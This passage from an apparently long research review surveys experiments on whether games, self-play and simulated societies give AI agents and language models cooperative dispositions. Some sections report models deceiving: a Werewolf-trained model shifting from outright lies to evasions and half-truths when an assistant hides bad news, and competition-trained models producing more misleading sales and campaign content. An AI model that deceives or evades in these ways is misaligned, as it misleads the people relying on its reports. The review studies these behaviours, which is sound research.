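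Training on hide-and-seek modestly improved the agents' general capability and produced teamwork. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a single hider. But teammates always received the same reward, so they had no conflict of interest to overcome, and the experiment therefore offers no evidence of a cooperative disposition.

### Rewards based on shared genes

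Any two hide-and-seek agents were either complete allies or complete opponents. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) propose giving agents partly shared interests. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff, where h is the fraction of their genes that match.

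In the first experiment, 64 agents each had six genes with two variants per gene, so every possible combination appeared once. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every other agent and could learn a separate response to each. Under the modified reward, an agent benefits from helping when h, the fraction of genes it shares with its partner, is greater than c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the partner gains. If the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 2.5, an agent should cooperate with anyone who matches it on at least three genes, which is 41 of the other 63 agents. The agents learned to cooperate roughly when this rule predicts, and agents trained without the shared rewards all defected.

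The match with Hamilton's rule is expected, because the reward includes the rule. The measure of similarity also makes cooperation easier than it is in nature. In biology, two random members of a population have a relatedness of zero, but two random agents in this experiment share about half their genes, which counts as a relatedness of 0.5. Helping a typical stranger therefore increases an agent's reward whenever the stranger gains more than twice what the agent loses.

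In a second experiment, each agent used the same strategy with all its neighbours. Agents cooperated more when most of their neighbours were genetically identical to them. Both experiments used a game with only two moves, and the cooperation followed from the reward. They did not test social skill or whether the cooperation would carry over to another situation.

In the open-ended part of the work, which is still a plan, Rosseau and colleagues want to put such agents in a large game world where they would gather food, fight, reproduce and pass on mutated genes. They predict an arms race of increasingly sophisticated strategies. In one of their examples, type A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other and fight over scarce food. A might learn to make peace between them, or to help one exterminate the other so that at least one of its relatives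 survives. The same reward could produce either strategy, and both would take social skill.

### A model that chooses the next task

In another approach to open-ended training, software chooses the tasks. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops methods that automatically generate environments at the limit of what an agent can do. Such methods usually rely on an estimate of how much the agent could still learn, which can be too low for a team that loses every match but is close to winning.

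In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) used an AI model to choose training battles for teams of agents controlling soldiers in the video game StarCraft II. After each round of training, the model watched a recording of a battle, read the team's win rate and chose the next battle. In one case, it kept a team on a battle the team had never won, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

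The researchers then trained the teams further on three new kinds of battle. The table gives average win rates over five seeds.

| New battle | Model saw video and text | Model saw text only | Random choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% |

Seeing the video made a large difference in two of the three battles. This result is evidence of general capability and teamwork, since each team shared one reward and fought the game's built-in opponents. Those opponents didn't learn, so the growing difficulty came from the model's choices rather than social interaction. A developer could ask such a model to look for agents that exploit each other, which might not show up in a score, but Pantè and colleagues used it only to train teams to win.

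### Language models that learn by playing games

Researchers now apply self-play to language models as well. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, all games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training included no such material. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the score only to 39.7%. Self-play produced a clear gain in general capability, but that gain has no bearing on whether the model would treat anyone well.

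*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative card game, Hanabi, in which players can see their partners' cards but not their own. Models trained on competitive games did best when several copies debated a question, while the model trained on Hanabi did best when copies worked on it together. A model trained only on noughts and crosses also got better at Hanabi. Some of what a model learns by competing therefore seems useful for cooperating, which fits the view that it is learning skills rather than motives.

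Social skills can serve cooperation or deception. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a set of games for testing language models, lists both cooperative planning and deception among the tasks that depend on working out what others know and want. In *Readable Minds* (2026), only language models with a memory based their deception in poker on what they had learned about an opponent. Memory would also help an agent return favours.

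*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the majority and everyone votes on whom to remove. A small language model first imitated winning players and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning and a penalty for unreadable moves. Because the model played on both sides, the same reward taught it to find hidden players and to play as a hidden player itself.

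| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, in the three training games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Games won, in three unfamiliar games | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Majority's votes that fell on a hidden player (training games) | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| Hidden players' speeches that blamed someone they knew to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Hidden players' speeches that contained a known falsehood (five of the six games) | 20% | 13% | 8% |

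The model learned to share information and coordinate votes when it was part of the majority. As a hidden player, it told fewer outright lies and made more accusations that nobody could disprove from the game record.

This change carried over to conversations outside the games, where an AI assistant had a reason to hide bad news. With longer training, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. About a quarter of conversations were truthful regardless of training length. This experiment comes closest of all these to testing a disposition. It suggests that the games made the model deceive more subtly without making it noticeably more or less honest.

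The model's skill at detecting deception generalised better than its skill at deceiving. Against an unfamiliar opponent, its win rate on the majority side rose from 41% to 57% during reinforcement learning, but its win rate as a hidden player stayed at 37.5%. The model had trained against only one opponent, though, and He and colleagues suspect that more varied opponents would teach it deception that works more widely. Training with varied partners, which helped Weis and colleagues' agents learn to cooperate, might therefore also make models better at deceiving.

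The gains in unfamiliar games were unreliable too. A second run of the same training reached 51%, then fell to 38%, slightly below where it started. When one model controlled both teams, training collapsed.

### Whether mixed motives favour cooperative uses

In games like Werewolf, one team can win only if the other loses, so deceiving the other team often helps a team win. People who favour social training can reply that most of life is not like this. In mixed-motive settings, where interests partly conflict and partly overlap, a socially skilled agent might do better by finding a good deal than by cheating.

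In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by self-play in the game Werewolf and in conversations between characters with conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller. In Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%, and werewolves that survived to the end hid their identity and manipulated votes more often than those that were voted out. In the conversations, the trained model got higher ratings for seeking compromise, showing empathy and looking for mutual benefit.

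The reply has some support, because these ratings were not part of the reward. But the reward did include scores for maintaining relationships and following social rules, so it already favoured pleasant behaviour. Some of the new behaviour is also hard to interpret. For example, one character who wanted fried chicken promised to go to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ended before then, so the model could not earn any reward for being an agent that keeps its promises.

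Overlapping interests are not always enough to keep an agent honest. A seller and a customer can both gain from a sale, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that competing for customers made two small language models less truthful. They trained the models on whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred, and did the same for election campaigns and social media posts. For each model, they measured five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. In the tenth case, the other model's social media posts became more accurate.

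Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested mixed motives more strictly by rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly divide items that they value differently. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other, and the agents swap valuations in the next round. If both always demand everything, they split the hats equally, and each earns 55 points over the two rounds, 50 in one and 5 in the other. If each leaves the hats to whoever values them more, each earns 100. But in each round, the agent that values the hats less gains 5 points by demanding everything.

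Several language models started with cooperative tendencies, but ordinary reinforcement learning led them to play greedily in all three games. The resulting agents could even exploit a much larger model that was too willing to cooperate. So agents may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation is the most profitable use of social skill in the long run.

Piche and colleagues got better results with a different learning rule, called Advantage Alignment. An ordinary learner strengthens moves that earn it more than expected. The new rule adds a term proportional to

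(how much better than expected the agent has recently done) × (how much better than expected the move is for its partner).

If the agent has recently earned 2 points more than expected, a move that gives its partner 3 extra points gets a boost of 6, multiplied by a constant. If it has earned 2 points less than expected, the same move gets an equal penalty. Agents trained this way learned to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with greedy partners. They earned more together than ordinary learners, and a greedy agent trained against a fixed copy of one of them could not exploit it.

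That is better evidence of a cooperative disposition than the other experiments, because the behaviour held up against a partner trying to exploit it. But the evidence comes only from games the agents had trained on. The environment also didn't produce the behaviour alone, since the researchers had built reciprocity into the learning rule, which needed access to the partner's rewards during training. Ordinary learning might do better with more varied partners, as it did for Weis and colleagues' small networks.

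## How framing, payoffs, memory and model choice change cooperation among language models

Researchers also study cooperation in language models that have finished training. The models don't learn from the games they play, so the experiments measure the disposition they acquired in earlier training. That training used a vast amount of human writing and then, for most of these models, examples or feedback that taught them to be helpful. The experiments therefore test how robust the resulting cooperation is, not whether a game environment could produce it.

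*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A program writes out the rules and payoffs as text, asks the model to choose an option, and reads the choice from its reply. In a repeated game, the program adds the result to a written history and asks again. The partner is usually a copy of the same model or a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. Replies are partly random, so researchers repeat each game and report the share of cooperative choices.

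How often a model cooperates can change for different reasons. A model that stops cooperating when its partner can no longer retaliate may be responding to weaker incentives. If it stops when only the wording changes, and the choices and payoffs stay the same, its cooperation is fragile. A high rate of cooperation can also be an artefact, because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and a model may repeat a familiar answer without working out what its choice would do.

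### Different wording for the same choice

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a choice that every living person was supposedly making. In one prompt, anyone who chose A would survive, and anyone who chose B would die if fewer than half of all people chose B. In the other, anyone who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The two prompts describe the same consequences except in an exact tie.

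Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

This is strong evidence that wording can reverse a model's choice, but weaker evidence about cooperation. Everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, so A is not a selfish choice that harms the group. The first prompt also states that A is safe, whereas the model has to work that out from the second.

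Wording also affects cooperation in real social dilemmas. The 2026 paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent had a persona. When two language models played each other, agents whose personas were written as descriptions cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents whose personas were stated plainly. Describing the game in moral terms generally increased cooperation. Changing the format of the game's history usually moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points, so models don't respond strongly to every change in presentation.

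A pair of models can magnify a small change in wording, because each reacts to the other's altered behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures this by comparing the effect of a change when two models play each other with its effect when a model plays against fixed strategies. Testing only against fixed strategies could miss this magnification.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt gave a score for how similar an agent was to its partner. Agents cooperated less when the prompt expressed the same information as a score for how different they were. An agent can sensibly cooperate with a similar partner because a near-copy is likely to make the same choice, but that reason applies whether the prompt scores similarity or difference.

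### The size of the numbers

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether five commercial models behave differently when a game's payoffs are rescaled, which leaves the better choice unchanged. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10.

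The team multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games per model at each scale. Each agent's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when the prompt described them as cooperative.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Effect of "cooperative" when no penalty exceeded 1 | Effect of "cooperative" at larger scales |
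|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation varied with the scale of the payoffs by more than chance would explain, but the direction differed between models. The average across all five models varied by only 15 points, although Grok's cooperation varied by 64. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but their responses are usually modest and go in the same direction within a given game.

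The largest changes occurred with small fractions, which rarely appear as payoffs in text and which models may process differently from whole numbers. This could explain the result, but Han and colleagues could not separate it from several other explanations. The softmax rule that makes some learning agents sensitive to reward scale doesn't apply here, because these models were not learning values from rewards.

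The reversed effect of the word "cooperative" is even harder to explain. A model told to be cooperative in an interrogation might try to cooperate with the police, which in the usual story means betraying its partner. The study did not test this explanation, which would not by itself account for why two models showed the reversal only at small scales. A developer can't assume that telling a model to be cooperative will produce cooperation.

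Han and colleagues ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties while telling the model to maximise its reward, so the researchers treat the languages as five different prompts and do not attribute the differences to language or culture. The results for scale are sounder because the wording within each language stayed the same when the numbers changed.

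This sensitivity to scale is a form of fragility because a deployed agent could face the same dilemma, with the same incentives, in cents, dollars or thousands of dollars.

### How much of the past a model can see

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate more when they can see more of a game's history. Copies of seven openly available models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The team prompted the models to aim for their long-term reward and showed them between 0 and 80 previous rounds. They ran each combination three times.

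In one of the games, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus. The table shows how often models cooperated in some of the combinations, depending on how many past rounds they could see.

| Game | Model | 1 round | 5 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 36% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
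| Public goods | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 75% | 53% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 50% | 4% |
| Public goods | Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Llama-4-Scout | 0% | 99% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues classify cooperation as declining with more visible history in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in a trust game, for example, fell from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at or above 95%, excluding the shortest histories, with which many models cooperated little.

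The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. With a long history, a single defection may keep prompting retaliation after it would have dropped out of a shorter one.

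These agents got stuck in a pattern that hurt both of them, even though it is sensible to distrust a partner that often defects. In the trust game, Gemma's cooperation fell from 51% when it could see two past rounds to about 10% when it could see 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Most earlier experiments lasted no more than ten rounds, so they could not have detected this.

More training could prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into defection at some other history lengths.

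The team selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of learning to think ahead from the effect of learning to cooperate. Either way, the new behaviour came from direct training, and it carried over to games the model had not trained on.

### Reasoning, sanctions and incentives

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared some early reasoning models with ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. The prompt did not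 give the copies a goal.

One group allowed sanctions. Its members got 20 extra tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or take three away. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
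| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |

Most figures for the models are averages over five runs, but budget limits allowed only one run of o3-mini at its high setting. Llama contributed as much as people did but almost never punished anyone, so these models don't simply copy how people punish. The study does not show whether the models punished free riders or contributors, whom people in some cities punish heavily.

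Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse on average at sustaining cooperation, but the models also differed in their training, which may explain some of the gap. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with more reasoning, as did punishment relative to reward. At the high setting, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

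Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by turning written reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning usually worsened the decline in cooperation that came with longer memory. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in one game when it gave only its choice, but 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to list past defections and justify retaliating.

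Newer models often defect even without reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points. In four one-off social dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and switching off Gemini's reasoning made no difference. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. A model that defects under these conditions is following its instructions, so this is not evidence of fragile cooperation.

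Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate. They ran each combination of models three times. In the table, 0% means groups earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Change to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The same partners meet again with a probability of 80% | 59% |
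| Partners change each round, but agents can see a new partner's recent record | 32% |
| The record also covers how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 23% |
| Agents can let a mediator choose for them, under rules they voted on | 70% |
| Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

The models usually justified their choices by the points they could earn, so much of the rise in cooperation is a sensible response to better incentives. Cooperation increased further when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, but that effect involves selection over generations.

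When the same partners met repeatedly, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation. That is reasonable, because in the prisoner's dilemma the models played, cooperating can already be the better strategy when that chance is above 50%. The weak effect of reputation is harder to justify. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Reputation also worked slightly better when another round was less likely, even though a good reputation is worth less then.

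### Whether the model understands the game

A model can appear reliably cooperative only because the name of an option suggests the right answer. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of four models cooperated at or near 100% whenever the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Changing the framing or rescaling the payoffs made no difference. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an inconsistent mixture of the two.

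A model can still recognise the payoffs of a familiar game when the labels are neutral. A better check for reliance on memory is to change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. The design in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version of the repeated dilemma where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. An agent that still defects in this version is probably relying on its memory of the usual game.

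de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a similar game to compare two generations of models. The older ones, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time even though cooperating was always better for them. Some of their choices in ordinary dilemmas may therefore reflect confusion about the payoffs. The newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time.

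In the main experiment, a model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The prompt described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or gave no information about its reputation. The partner played either a generous or an extortionate strategy, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. Partners with cooperative expressions looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, those with competitive expressions showed the reverse, and the rest kept a neutral face. Each older model played 39 games under each of the 18 combinations of reputation, strategy and expression, and each newer model played ten under each.

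The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation (62%) than a bad one (42%). The partner's strategy accounted for 84% of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors, compared with 25% for reputation. Facial expressions had no clear overall effect.

The older models responded to faces, cooperating 55% of the time with partners that looked cooperative and 44% with those that looked competitive. The newer models relied mostly on what their partner did, which is a better guide to its future behaviour than a picture or description. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training data and size as well as in reasoning. The partners were also scripted and never adapted to the models.

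These results qualify the claim that reasoning undermines cooperation. When the partner was generous and the game continued, reasoning models cooperated at a high rate. In the last round against generous partners, however, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one.

### Differences between models, and the strongest ones

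Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompts labeled the options with neutral letters, in random order. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but scores for coordination and strategic thinking varied much less. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

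The four strongest Claude models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Rates in other families changed considerably between versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3, while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so not all recent OpenAI models cooperate as rarely as GPT-5 Mini.

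These rates also depend on which partners the models played against. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected, so its average would fall if it met more defectors, even if its policy stayed the same. The strongest models played only against scripted strategies, once per combination of game and strategy, whereas most of the weaker ones also played against each other. Affonso's ranking is therefore better evidence of large differences between models than of any one model's exact rate.

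In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the final round, despite doing so in more than half of the earlier ones. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. That would be closer to a cooperative disposition than anything trained agents have shown in simple games, but Claude may simply not have considered that the game was ending. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected after being told to maximise its own points. Even if some Claude models are inclined to cooperate, a user's instruction might override that inclination.

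Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest models in any of these studies, and all three are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026. The evidence on memory comes from much smaller models, and most of the evidence on payoff size comes from the cheap versions that developers sell for simple tasks. Wang and Zhang tested many models but added up the results by model family, so their totals can't show whether stronger models were less sensitive to wording.

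Some of the weaknesses will probably matter less in stronger models. The newer models in de Melo and colleagues' study no longer misunderstood a simple game, and several of the more capable models in the memory study kept cooperating even though they often mentioned past defections in their reasoning. But models that understand a game can still differ in what they do when defecting is safe, as Claude and GPT-5.2 did in the last round. Cooperation has also risen in some model families and fallen in others as the models improved, so a developer would have to measure it again with each new version.

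## Simulated societies of language models, including recreated ancestral conditions

Hubinger raised the possibility of isolating whatever made people cooperative in the ancestral human environment. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, simulated a small version of that environment with language-model agents.

### A hunter-gatherer world

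Each agent has health points, which fall a little at every step and more after an injury. It can regain them by gathering plants, which is safe, or by hunting animals, which yields more but is dangerous. Agents hunt more successfully together. They can also talk, give health points away, rob and fight. An agent that is old and healthy enough can reproduce, but doing so uses up many of its health points. Its young start with so few points that they usually need food from a parent.

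A prompt gives each agent one of four dispositions. Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well in return. Kin-focused agents help only their relatives. Selfish agents help nobody, and they want to reproduce but do not care for their young. Offspring always inherit their parents' disposition.

Every run started with two agents of each type. The table shows in how many runs each type survived to step 80. More than one type could survive in the same run.

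| World | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dispositions hidden from other agents | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the standard world, kin-focused agents benefited from group hunts but spent their surplus on their families, which eventually grew large enough to support themselves. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared food with each other and excluded free riders, while selfish agents attacked each other. When dispositions were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and their behaviour never looked hostile.

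Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection consistently favours cooperation. Their firmest result is the success of kin-focused agents in the standard world, because these agents also did best in most runs with two other models. The other evidence is weaker. With four runs per variant, a difference between three survivals and one could easily be luck, and reciprocal agents survived the standard world no more often than selfish ones. Selfish agents were also handicapped by neglecting their young, which usually need feeding. A biologist would expect natural selection to favour parents that feed their young, so the kin-focused type is arguably the better model of evolved self-interest.

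More importantly for environment design, the experimenters assigned the dispositions through prompts, so the study tests which dispositions survive in this world, not whether any would arise there.

The result for limited communication also reversed between versions of the study. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used an older model and presented example runs in which selfish agents took over. They explained that moral agents wasted time negotiating. In the 2026 version, reciprocal agents survived most often, reportedly because cooperative agents can trust each other without long negotiation. Both explanations are plausible, so a plausible explanation of why one type won is little evidence that it would win again.

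### Passing strategies to new generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents pass on advice instead of a fixed disposition. Twelve copies of a model each start with 10 units and write a short strategy. Over 12 rounds they alternate between donor and recipient, always with a new partner, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. The donor can see what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents then survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasts ten generations.

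Wealth compounds in this game. If everyone always gives away 10% of their units, the average agent ends with about 19. If everyone gives half, the average is about 394, and if they give everything, it is 30,720. A modest difference in generosity can therefore produce a large difference in final wealth.

Vallinder and Hughes ran each of three models five times. On average, wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. This ranking held when they changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3. With Claude, wealth rose less when donors were shown only one past donation.

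Even Claude agents learned to cooperate in only three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity. If so, whether it cooperates would depend on the first few strategies the model happens to write. But even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs were also the two least generous at the start.

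In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average wealth increased among Claude agents, changed little among GPT-4o agents and fell sharply among Gemini agents, which punished in 14% of encounters. Claude agents punished in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, so any benefit probably came from the threat of punishment, unless the increase was due to chance.

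Selection may not explain Claude's growing generosity either. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Donations could therefore have risen for Claude and fallen for GPT-4o even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this kind of drift, though its agents did arithmetic and had no chance to cooperate. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, where agents were replaced at random, it still rose from 38% to 67%. The smaller rise could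 be chance, or rewording alone could have produced about half of the improvement.

A second market charged agents for the length of their output but not for mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also worked through fewer steps, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. A developer who kept the agents that cost least to run might likewise unintentionally change how cooperative they are.

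### Repeated play and rival teams

One theory holds that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups sustain human cooperation only together. In this theory, as in Choi and Bowles's account of parochial altruism, conflict with outsiders helps produce kindness within the group. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested the theory on three small models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*.

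Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. With repeated play only, there were no teams and each agent played every other agent. With rivalry only, two teams of three competed for the higher total score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the combined condition, the teams competed but agents also played their teammates. The table shows average cooperation over five tournaments per condition.

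| Model | Repeated play only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination increased cooperation in two of the three models, though both still defected in most rounds. The exception, Cogito, also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

The prompts offer a simpler explanation than the theory. The agents' stated goal was the highest personal score in the first condition, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent aiming for a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so the group goal removes the dilemma between teammates. Consistent with this explanation,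 most of the increase came from games between teammates.

Agents in the combined condition also cooperated more on their first move against an opponent whose team they didn't know. Qwen3 cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 27% under repeated play alone, and Phi-4 cooperated 43% of the time, compared with 29%. But two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so the group goal could explain this too. Giving agents the same goal in every condition would better test whether rivalry itself matters.

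### Sharing a fishery

Agents can also fail to cooperate because they misjudge the consequences of their actions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons and then 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

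Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within about two months. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

Agents did much better when the prompt warned that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues think most models had failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. The warning gave the agents the sustainable amount as well as a moral principle, so it may have corrected their arithmetic without making them give more weight to each other's interests.

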